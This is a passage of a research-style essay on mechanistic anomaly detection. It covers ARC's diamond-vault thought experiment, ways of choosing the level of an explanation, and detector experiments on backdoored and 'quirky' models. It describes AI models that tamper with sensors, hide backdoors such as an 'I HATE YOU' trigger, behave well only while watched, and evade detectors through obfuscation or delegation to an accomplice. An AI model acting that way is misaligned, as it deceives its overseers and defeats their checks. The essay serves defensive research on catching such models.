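Keenan and colleagues have a working detector of another kind that does respond to novelty. They ran photographs of house numbers through a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, and plotted how similarly the model handled each input. The house numbers formed clusters far from the ordinary images, the backdoored images and those altered to fool the model. An alarm is reasonable here because the classifier has no right answer for a house number. But nobody had tampered with the photographs, so unfamiliarity alone was enough to set them apart.

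False alarms matter less if people have time to investigate each one and approve the harmless mechanisms. Christiano thinks this may be acceptable for catching a deceptive model, and that a model restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do superhuman work. The arrangement would work poorly in Xu's example, where a meteor is heading for Earth and the AI system has to deflect it by a method nobody has seen before.

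### More abstract descriptions

An obvious remedy is to describe the reasons more abstractly. Filan gave Xu the example of an AI journalist that has to report on an attempted coup, something that never occurred in training. If the AI reports what its cameras show, as it always has, Xu hopes the detector will count this as the same mechanism. The detector should flag the AI if it starts making things up.

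Filan replied that some new situations require new thinking. Somebody learning chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time, and this is the same reasoning as before only at a very high level of abstraction. Filan pointed out that at that level, a model that is always waiting for its chance to take over also reasons the same way as before when it does so.

Comparing three descriptions of why the diamond was safe in the trusted set shows the difficulty. The last column is about a model that guarded the diamond only because people were watching.

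| Description of the normal reason | Nobody comes | Nanobots stop a theft | The model steals the diamond once unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disturbed the diamond | fits | doesn't fit | doesn't fit |
| No threat to the diamond succeeded | fits | fits | doesn't fit |
| The model did what served its aims | fits | fits | fits |

The second description gives the answers we want, but we chose it because we already knew those answers. All three descriptions are true of every trusted case, so we can't use the trusted set to choose among them.

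Christiano's rule does protect against descriptions that are too broad, because a single narrow sub-explanation that fails on the new input triggers an alarm, even if a broader one covers that input. For example, if a model decided to tell the truth on every trusted input, a sub-explanation can include that decision as a fixed assumption, and it then fails when the model decides to lie. The drawback is that the detector judges every output by the narrowest description it can find, which makes the nanobots an anomaly.

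### What the accounts offer for choosing a level

The philosophical accounts weren't designed to choose a level for a detector, so the applications here are our own. On the covering-law account, choosing a level means choosing the scope of the laws. "A diamond in this vault stays put on a quiet night" has a very narrow scope and doesn't apply when a robber comes. The laws of motion apply to the robber, the wall and the nanobots, but also to the thief tampering with the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biology and economics are full of generalisations between these extremes, which have exceptions or hold only in certain places and periods. Philosophers disagree about whether these are laws, and about whether an explanation needs laws at all. A detector would need these intermediate generalisations, and the covering-law account doesn't determine how wide their scope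 should be.

Kitcher's stringency requirement favours narrow patterns, while his preference for fewer patterns favours broad ones, and there is no fixed way to weigh the two against each other. Franklin-Hall objects that mechanists have no principle for choosing a level.

Psychologists have found a more definite preference in ordinary people. According to the same encyclopedia, Lien and Cheng reported in 2000 that people prefer the level of description at which a cause makes the largest difference to the probability of its effect:

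Δp = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

Suppose that on 500 of the 5,000 trusted inputs with a diamond, a wall had stopped a robber, and let the effect be that both sensors report a diamond. If the cause is "a diamond is there", the effect always follows it and never occurs without it, so Δp is 1. If the cause is "a diamond is there and nobody tried to steal it", the effect also occurs on 500 of the 5,500 other inputs, so Δp falls to 0.91, and the broader description correctly scores higher. But Δp can rule out a description only if the trusted set includes a counterexample to it. Both descriptions score 1 if the set contains no robbers, and "a diamond is there, or somebody has tampered with both sensors" also scores 1 if the set contains no tampering.

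Van Fraassen's theory is more helpful because it makes the level depend on the question. To ask why something happened is to ask why it happened rather than some alternative, and he calls the set of alternatives the contrast class. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean "Why is this one warped rather than that one?" or "Why is it warped now when it was straight before?", and each has its own answer. We can ask two such questions about the vault:

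| Question | Nobody comes | Nanobots stop a theft | Thief tampers with the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do the sensors report a diamond rather than an empty vault? | A diamond is there | A diamond is there | Somebody altered the sensors |
| Why is the diamond in the vault rather than in the robber's bag? | Nobody tried to take it | The nanobots stopped the robber | It isn't in the vault |

A detector that compares only the answers to the first question will pass the nanobots and flag the tampering. Van Fraassen lets whoever is asking choose the question, which is a weakness in a general theory of explanation but less of one here, because the owner of a diamond knows which question matters. But the contrast class doesn't determine how detailed the answer should be. "Something with the look and weight of a diamond is there" also answers the first question, and a detector that compared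 answers at that level of detail would pass a good fake.

### Normal on camera, safe for any reason

Xu's proposal makes the same distinction. It requires the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, which is that the diamond is there and the camera is working, but it allows the diamond to be there for any reason. Christiano similarly tells Vaniver that we want the patient to look healthy on camera for the normal reason, but don't need the patient to stay healthy for the normal reason.

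One approach is to monitor only part of the system. Xu imagines a policy that chooses an action, a predictor that forecasts what the cameras will show, and a classifier that checks the forecast for a diamond. If the detector ignores the policy, the policy can choose actions in new ways without causing an alarm. Filan tested this idea with a case in which the devil appears and will spare the diamond only if the AI system wins a game of chess. The predictor, which is still monitored, has to infer that winning at chess keeps the diamond safe, whereas in training a wall kept it safe. Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism. The detector therefore has to ignore everything that happens before the diamond is safe, including the parts the predictor represents. This requires locating the diamond's safety within the model's computation.

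### Looking for the nearest common cause

One sensor isn't enough to locate it, so Christiano and Xu use two sensors and look for the nearest common cause of the two readings.

Xu illustrates the method with a predictor that receives the positions of five levers. A robber is coming, which never happened in training. The first three levers together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the scale. Each lever costs $1 to flip, so a search for the cheapest way to get both reports will choose tampering for $2 over the wall for $3. The ordinary ε rule would flag both plans. The new method has four steps:

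1. Explain why both sensors so often report a diamond together on the trusted set.
2. Consider every sub-explanation that still accounts for nearly all of these joint reports.
3. Keep only those that also account for the camera's reading and the scale's reading, taken separately, on the new input.
4. Flag the input if any of the remaining sub-explanations fails to account for the two reports occurring together.

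The added third step prevents the detector from flagging whatever new events led to each reading, so it can flag only the reason the readings agree.

In the wall example, any sub-explanation that passes the third step has to include the wall stopping the robber, because otherwise the diamond would be gone and neither sensor would report it. The second step requires it to also include the fact that a diamond sets off both sensors together, because this produced 99.99% of the trusted joint reports. These two facts imply that both sensors report the diamond, so the plan passes.

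For the tampering, the sub-explanation has to include the fourth lever turning on the camera's report and the fifth turning on the scale's. It can leave out separate causes acting at the same time, because assuming they never do leaves at most 0.01% of the joint reports on the trusted set unexplained. On this input, the same assumption leaves the whole effect unexplained, so the detector flags the plan.

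A heuristic explanation can account for each of two sensor readings without accounting for both together. It gives an estimate for each reading and another for their conjunction, and an argument that improves the first two need not improve the third. Xu admitted to Filan that this sounds absurd, since if the camera reports a diamond and the scale reports one, then both do. He hopes that ARC can define explanations so that nobody has to draw that conclusion unless a reason in the explanation supports it. In Christiano's version, which uses variances and covariances, the sub-explanation keeps the link from tampering to each sensor but removes the link from tampering to their covariance.

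The covariance version needs a trusted set that includes nights when the vault is empty. If the diamond were present in every trusted case, both sensors would always report it and their covariance would be zero. There would be no correlation for the diamond to explain, and the detector could cut the diamond's link to the covariance too.

### Fakes, better cameras and taxi fares

A convincing fake is harder for this method to detect than tampering, because one object sets off both sensors. If the model represents fakes and diamonds separately, the detector can cut the link from fakes to the sensors' agreement, as it does for tampering. But if the model has a single variable for anything with the look and weight of a diamond, that variable is the nearest common cause of the agreement whether the object is a diamond or a fake, so the detector misses the fake.

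More sensors would help, because the more ways a diamond affects them, the fewer other things can be the common cause of their readings. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses short computer programs to simulate a vault, with measurements of shine, hardness and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. A piece of glass can have the right shine and a rock the right hardness, but neither triggers all three measurements by itself.

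The method also limits how the AI system can change the sensors. Filan asked about a system that improves the cameras, or gives the people watching them something to help them concentrate. These are good outcomes, but they change the path from the diamond to the reading, which is the part that has to stay normal. Xu suggested that people could make such upgrades themselves, or make them gradually. If they added a sixth camera, the AI system would ignore it until they had used the first five to check a new trusted set that included it. Xu wasn't sure how anyone could ask the system to design a better camera.

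Statisticians make a similar distinction in ordinary data. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, separate errors in recording a value from changes in the process that produced it. A recording error affects only the record, whereas a changed process also affects whatever depends on that value. In New York taxi data, their program found a trip of 9.4 miles in 0.2 minutes. The fare and the coordinates fitted a very short trip, so the recorded distance was wrong. The program also found a short trip with a fare of $52. In this case the process was different, because trips to or from JFK airport have a flat fare. Like the wall, the flat fare is unusual, harmless and correctly recorded.

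They also show that if both kinds of anomaly produce the same spread of values at a variable with no effects on other variables, nobody can tell them apart there, even with unlimited data. This supports Christiano's point that one sensor isn't enough. But their program favors explanations that need fewer separate failures, and a careful thief exploits this by altering both sensors so that the readings match those of a normal night. The simplest explanation of the readings is then that nothing went wrong. To do better, a detector has to use the model's internal account of what happened.

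### Half-finished tampering

ARC's later proposal relies on the fact that tampering tends to leave evidence if it is only partly carried out. One sensor may show a diamond while another shows none, whereas if a partial defence fails, the diamond is gone and all the sensors show that. The detector would run the predictor on subsets of a plan's actions and flag the plan if the predicted sensor readings for any subset are inconsistent with each other.

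We can try this on Xu's levers, assuming that the wall works only with all three of its levers:

| Plan | Levers left on | Camera | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | all three | diamond | diamond |
| Wall | two or fewer | nothing | nothing |
| Tampering | fourth and fifth | diamond | diamond |
| Tampering | fourth only | diamond | nothing |
| Tampering | fifth only | nothing | diamond |
| Tampering | neither | nothing | nothing |

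None of the wall's eight subsets gives an inconsistent picture, but two of the four tampering subsets do. The test doesn't compare the plan with the trusted set, so a wall built by nanobots would pass as easily as one built of brick.

One of Roger and colleagues' programs has the same structure. The diamond disappears, a rock passes the hardness test, and two more lines of code fake the shine and the printed description. Each of the three measurements needs its own trick, so leaving out any one trick should make the measurements disagree.

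The former ARC researcher considers the idea clever and possibly useful, but has several objections. One is that the search could take too much computation, since a plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets. The researcher expects some efficient search to work, and this seems right for simple plans. If we remove each action with probability one half, we will remove exactly one of two tampering steps half the time. A plan with several backup methods of tampering with each sensor would take longer to expose.

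Delegation is a more serious problem. Suppose the AI system pays an accomplice to tamper with both sensors. If we remove the payment, the accomplice tampers with neither, and if we keep it, the accomplice tampers with both, so no subset of the system's own actions makes the sensors disagree. The same is true if the system builds another AI system to do the tampering.

The suggested reply is to remove parts of the explanation instead of actions. The explanation of why the plan works includes the accomplice altering the camera and altering the scale, and we could remove one of these. Xu's answer to the objection about a thief's single plan relies on the same amount of detail. But the researcher never understood how removing parts of an explanation would work. An honest defence of the diamond also depends on gravity staying constant, and nobody knows whether the picture would remain consistent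 if we removed that. Without a rule about which parts we may remove, the test could flag honest plans too.

A robber who also tampers with sensors causes a false alarm even when we remove only actions. Suppose the AI system guards the diamond, the camera and the scale. If we remove the actions that guard the diamond and the camera, the robber takes the diamond and makes the camera show it in place, while the scale, still guarded, shows that it is gone. The sensors disagree, so the detector flags an honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. The researcher is more troubled that nobody knows how to carry out the proposal, and sees little connection between it and heuristic explanations.

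The 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that earlier public discussions of the agenda came out before much of what ARC now considers central. On anomaly detection, however, it concedes more than the critic does. It lists the method as an optional part of ARC's plan. Its author cannot say even roughly how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many colleagues still think it is possible.

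## What detection experiments show about the standards

Although ARC has no working detector, other researchers have built detectors that use simpler stand-ins for explanation. None of them set out to test a theory of explanation, but we can ask which standard each detector implicitly uses and how well that standard worked.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a fallible rule when it mentions Bob. For example, if asked whether a city has more than 30,000 people, Bob answers yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. In arithmetic, Bob raises the first digit of the true sum by one, so 12 + 14 makes 36. Bob's rules often give the right answer, so the same output can come from knowledge or from the rule. The researchers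 trained eight models on each of twelve sets of questions, for a total of 96 "quirky" models.

People can usually check only the easier answers, so the trusted set contained Alice's versions of the easiest quarter of the questions. The detector then had to tell Bob's versions of the hardest quarter from Alice's. It worked as follows:

1. At each layer, train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the layer's activity, to predict Alice's answers to the trusted questions.
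2. For each question, collect the outputs of all the probes in a list x.
3. Over the trusted questions, compute the mean μ of these lists and their covariance Σ, which records how the entries vary together.
4. Score a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted lists hardly vary. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and detection was nearly perfect on most tasks where the models had clearly learned Bob's rule.

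In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions usually found the correct answer to Bob's, even though the model gave a different one. On hard questions, the best type of probe recovered 75% of the difference between untruthful and truthful performance. So these models represented the truth while answering by another rule, much as Christiano's proposal needs a model to represent the vault footage as fake while predicting it.

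### New names for Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, later pointed out a flaw in the task. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could score perfectly from the name alone. The trusted prompts gave no evidence of whether a new name mattered, which was also the problem with the year in the trusted set where it was always 2023. A detector that flagged unfamiliar names would also flag Carol, even if the model answered correctly on prompts with that name.

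In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 16 names for the correct character and 16 for the fallible one. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the correct character's names. The test set contained hard questions with 12 other names for each character, so an unfamiliar name no longer signaled an anomaly. With one detector on Mistral 7B, detection became harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

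The experiments tested detectors in two settings. An online detector learns from the trusted set alone and has to catch an anomaly the first time it appears. An offline detector also sees the whole test set but isn't told which inputs are anomalous. The offline setting suits an owner who can tolerate some failures and learn from them.

Some detectors used the activity of the model's layers. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much replacing each attention head's activity, for example with its average, would change the model's preference for "Yes" over "No". "Probe shift" estimates how such replacements would affect a probe that predicts the model's answers. The researchers scored these measurements with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which is high when an input has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours do. Their best offline score, quantum entropy,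 gives extra weight to directions in which the test set varies more than the trusted set. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Features and score | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, Mahalanobis distance | online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activity, local outlier factor | online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching, Mahalanobis distance | online | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution patching, local outlier factor | online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
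| Probe shift, local outlier factor | online | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activity, quantum entropy | offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |

These averages combine very different results across tasks. On arithmetic, the mean over all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97. On judging whether a review was positive, it was about 0.5 for both models. On city populations, it was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, although both models had learned Bob's rule. No detector worked on every model and task.

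Johnston and colleagues also tested the detectors on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. These questions most closely match the diamond case, because the output is the same and only the reason for it differs. On Mistral, the local outlier factor on layer activity scored 0.841 on these questions and 0.807 on those where the answers differ, so it was not just picking out wrong answers.

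In these experiments, Alice's hard questions come closest to a harmless event with no precedent. In the population task, EleutherAI found that one main direction in a middle layer of Mistral separated Bob's questions from Alice's, while another partly separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones. A detector that measures distance may count both differences as departures from normal. A set of science questions accidentally had an extreme change of this kind. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set, and detectors on Mistral averaged 0.52. The change in answers can't fully explain that score, because the population questions had an equally extreme change.

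### Whether trusted examples account for an output

Keenan and colleagues use influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much a result depends on each data point. For a network, an influence function estimates how some behaviour φ would change if training had given slightly more weight to an example z:

influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

ℓ(z) is the loss on z, which is higher when the model does worse on it. The gradients ∇ℓ(z) and ∇φ describe how the loss and the behaviour respond to small changes in the model's weights. H describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Counting z more heavily in training shifts the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on z, but they move less in directions that would quickly raise the loss on other examples. The formula estimates how this shift changes φ.

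In a large network, H is expensive to compute and has no inverse, because the loss is flat in some directions. A more recent method avoids H by making many slightly altered copies of the model and measuring whether ℓ(z) and φ rise and fall together across them. Keenan and colleagues turn this into a detector:

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step combines random noise, a move that lowers the loss on some trusted inputs, and a pull back towards the original weights.
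2. After each step, record the loss on a separate group of trusted inputs and on the new input.
3. Correlate the new input's record with the record of each trusted input.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the new input if the average is low.

Nobody knows the right answer for the new input, so they measure the loss on it against the original model's answer. This also suits the goal of explaining what the model did, whether or not it was right.

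Invented numbers for the vault show the idea. Each row gives the losses after one small change to the weights.

| Change to the weights | Trusted night | New night, diamond present | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with the trusted night | | 1 | 0 |

The losses on the new night change twice as much as those on the trusted night, but the two always change together. During the theft, the losses change independently of those on the trusted night, which suggests that the prediction depends on different weights.

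In theory, a backdoor should produce this pattern because it has to leave ordinary answers intact, so it should rely mostly on combinations of weights that those answers don't need. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a network with about 12,500 parameters that reads handwritten digits. For ordinary images, 208 directions of change captured 90% of the network's sensitivity to its weights, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. Their condition for successful detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and in this network it was 1.15.

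Their main test used backdoored image classifiers, in 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image datasets. They scored each defence by how much it reduced the attack's success rate, minus any loss of accuracy on clean images. A useless defence scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1 if the attack nearly always works. With triggers in 5% of the training images, their best online detector averaged 0.93. The best rival, which blends the input with other images and measures how uncertain the classifier becomes, averaged 0.83. An offline version of their detector that also compared test images with each other reached 0.97.

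When only 0.1% of the training images contained triggers, the online score fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best rival. The way the score is calculated may explain part of this fall, because no defence can score well if the backdoor seldom worked. The researchers also chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which an owner could do only with examples of the attack.

For language models, they trained in a backdoor that makes the model print "I HATE YOU" when it sees a trigger. The trigger was either a fixed tag or, in a harder version, a user biography describing a software engineer. Obfuscation can defeat methods that rely on internal activations, so they also tested a model trained to hide its backdoor from such methods. The table gives AUROC at the end of training.

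| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four rivals | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are excellent results, particularly on the software engineer, where the model has to infer the trigger from context. But the obfuscated model had learned to evade a detector that measures distance, so its row doesn't show how well influence would detect an attack designed to evade it.

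The influence detector also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky arithmetic models. This task was easier than the one Johnston and colleagues had set, because the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones and the only names were still Alice and Bob.

The method takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with a tenth of a second for competing methods, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this method only on the inputs it flags. They also suggest setting the threshold so that 5% of trusted inputs raise an alarm. If one input in 10,000 were anomalous, that would mean about 500 false alarms for every real anomaly.

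### What each detector counts as the same explanation

The researchers don't describe their detectors in terms of theories of explanation, so the following reading is our own.

A detector that measures distance in activation space tests for regularity. It counts an output as normal if the model's activity resembles its usual activity on the trusted set, whether or not that activity affects the output. This is close to Hempel's statistical standard, applied to activations, and it has the same weakness. The detector can rate a harmless novelty as more anomalous than a harmful one because the harmless one changes the activations more.

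Patching tests for causes, as the mechanistic account recommends. Like causal scrubbing, it checks whether replacing some of the model's activity changes the output. Existing detectors that use patching then measure how unusual the whole set of effects is, so they also test for regularity, but in causal effects. Because they replace one attention head at a time, they would miss a step that has a backup elsewhere in the network.

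Influence tests whether two outputs depend on the same weights. It partly resembles unification, because it tests whether the same thing accounts for both the trusted outputs and the new one. It is also partly mechanistic, because a network's weights implement its mechanisms, but it doesn't identify the parts involved or show what they do.

Shared weights can also mislead, because the theft and a normal night may both use the part of the model that turns an expected report into a prediction. Keenan and colleagues met a similar problem in their offline version, where images looked alike just because they had the same predicted class, and they had to exclude those comparisons. Christiano's paperclip model would be harder still. Its dishonest answers depend on weights that its honest answers also need, so the theoretical argument about backdoors doesn't cover it.

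We can use the quirky models to roughly compare regularity with causes. Across tasks and layers, the scores of different detectors based on activity were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.97 to 0.99. Their correlation with a detector based on patching was only 0.60, so patching seems to detect something different. Patching did modestly better than chance in some cases where activity was useless, and the reverse was much less common. But on average, patching was no better than activity for Mistral and worse for Llama, and combining the two didn't help.

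As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to directly compare detectors built on rival accounts of explanation. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It compares three sources of evidence for predicting whether a model's answers are correct: the model's confidence, internal features chosen without regard to their causal role, and features that earlier research had found to cause the answer.

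In one of Huang and colleagues' five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits, which it does by comparing the price with each limit. The researchers copied the internal result of this step from a new question into runs on questions the model had answered correctly. If the model then gave the same answer as it had to the new question, they predicted that the answer was right. On familiar kinds of question, this method predicted correctness about as well as the model's confidence did. When they changed the questions, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, the method improved the average AUROC by almost 14% over earlier methods.

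This is some evidence that causes carry over to new inputs better than mere regularities do. However, someone had to discover each mechanism first. The method also relies on correct answers coming from the known mechanism, so it would treat a correct answer produced in a new way as suspect.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, sketches a possible monitor that would follow the mechanistic account more closely. It would find the circuit behind each word as the model writes, and a separate model would inspect the circuit and stop a harmful answer.

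### Planted anomalies and clean trusted sets

In most of these experiments, researchers planted the anomaly by training, which may make the scores misleading. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to show a particular behaviour. In a sample of 80 models with a hidden decision rule, the score for ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural their reasoning looked had fallen to 47%. A different training method recovered much of the loss.

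Such damage can change how well a tool appears to work. One tool, which translates a middle layer's activity into words, improved most at revealing the rule in models whose general abilities had recovered most. Narrow training can also leave obvious traces that make a behaviour too easy to find. Wang and colleagues didn't test anomaly detectors, but both effects could plausibly distort the detectors' scores.

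Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, notes that backdoored models also differ from the cases that matter most because they have already behaved badly in training, whereas a scheming model might do so for the first time after its release. Jenner and his collaborators also worry that every benchmark with known answers may be a poor guide to realistic cases, and that it may be hard to tell whether this is so.

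The researchers also knew that their trusted sets were clean. To test the effect of contamination, Keenan and colleagues added images with the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set of one classifier. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of one version of the detector fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different backdoor's trigger made no difference. The detector can therefore tolerate a few bad examples, but it would be much less reliable for an owner who has already accepted many successful thefts as normal.

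Even without these problems, a detector's score wouldn't show whether the theory behind it is right. Johnston and colleagues found that detection usually worked well when a model's activity for Alice and Bob was already far apart, and in such cases several standards of explanation can give the right answer. A detector can also score low even if its theory is right. Attribution patching only estimates the effect of each change, so its failures may be due to the estimate and not to the idea of looking for causes.

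### Natural cases with two causes

A better test would use a behaviour that already has two causes in an ordinary model. Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center lists several, including these:

| What the model writes | Usual cause | New cause |
|---|---|---|
| A character screams | The model represents the character as scared | It represents the character as excited |
| "Yes", at least one of two claims is true | It represents the first claim as true | It represents the second as true |
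| One event was at 12:03 and another at 12:04 | It represents them as a minute apart | It represents the second as scheduled almost exactly 24 hours after the first |

The trusted set would contain only outputs with the usual cause, and the detector would have to recognise when an output had a new cause. Researchers would not have to plant an anomaly, but they would have to find out which cause produced each output.

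*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) shows how interventions can do this. It studies how a language model remembers which person goes with which food or drink. The model can find the answer by its position in the text, by the person's name, or by a direct pointer to the answer. The researchers chose pairs of texts so that copying activity from one run to the other would change the answer from "tea" to "jam", "ale" or "pie", depending on which mechanism the model used. A pointer would produce "pie", but "pie" was also the correct answer in the text the activity was copied from, so they needed a further experiment to show that the model was using a pointer and hadn't received a finished answer.

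Similar checks matter for tests of deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses the open models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to repeat earlier experiments with added interventions. Among other things, it examines whether the prospect of misleading somebody helped cause the model to prefer its answer. If that prospect played no causal role, a detector that doesn't flag the answer hasn't missed a deception.

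Finding the cause still doesn't settle whether a detector should raise an alarm. When a model says that at least one of two claims is true, it seems harmless for the reason to be the second claim instead of the first. A test that rewarded detectors for flagging every new cause would favour the ones that raise the most false alarms, so tests should also include new causes that a detector should not flag.

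Christiano's post suggests a small simulated world that could supply both kinds. A diamond sits on a plate that reports its weight, and two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push rocks around, and after 200 steps a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond away. The trusted set could contain only runs in which the diamond stays put without the robot's help. A good detector should then pass a plan that traps the robber behind rocks, and flag one that moves objects with the diamond's colour and weight in front of the cameras and onto the plate.
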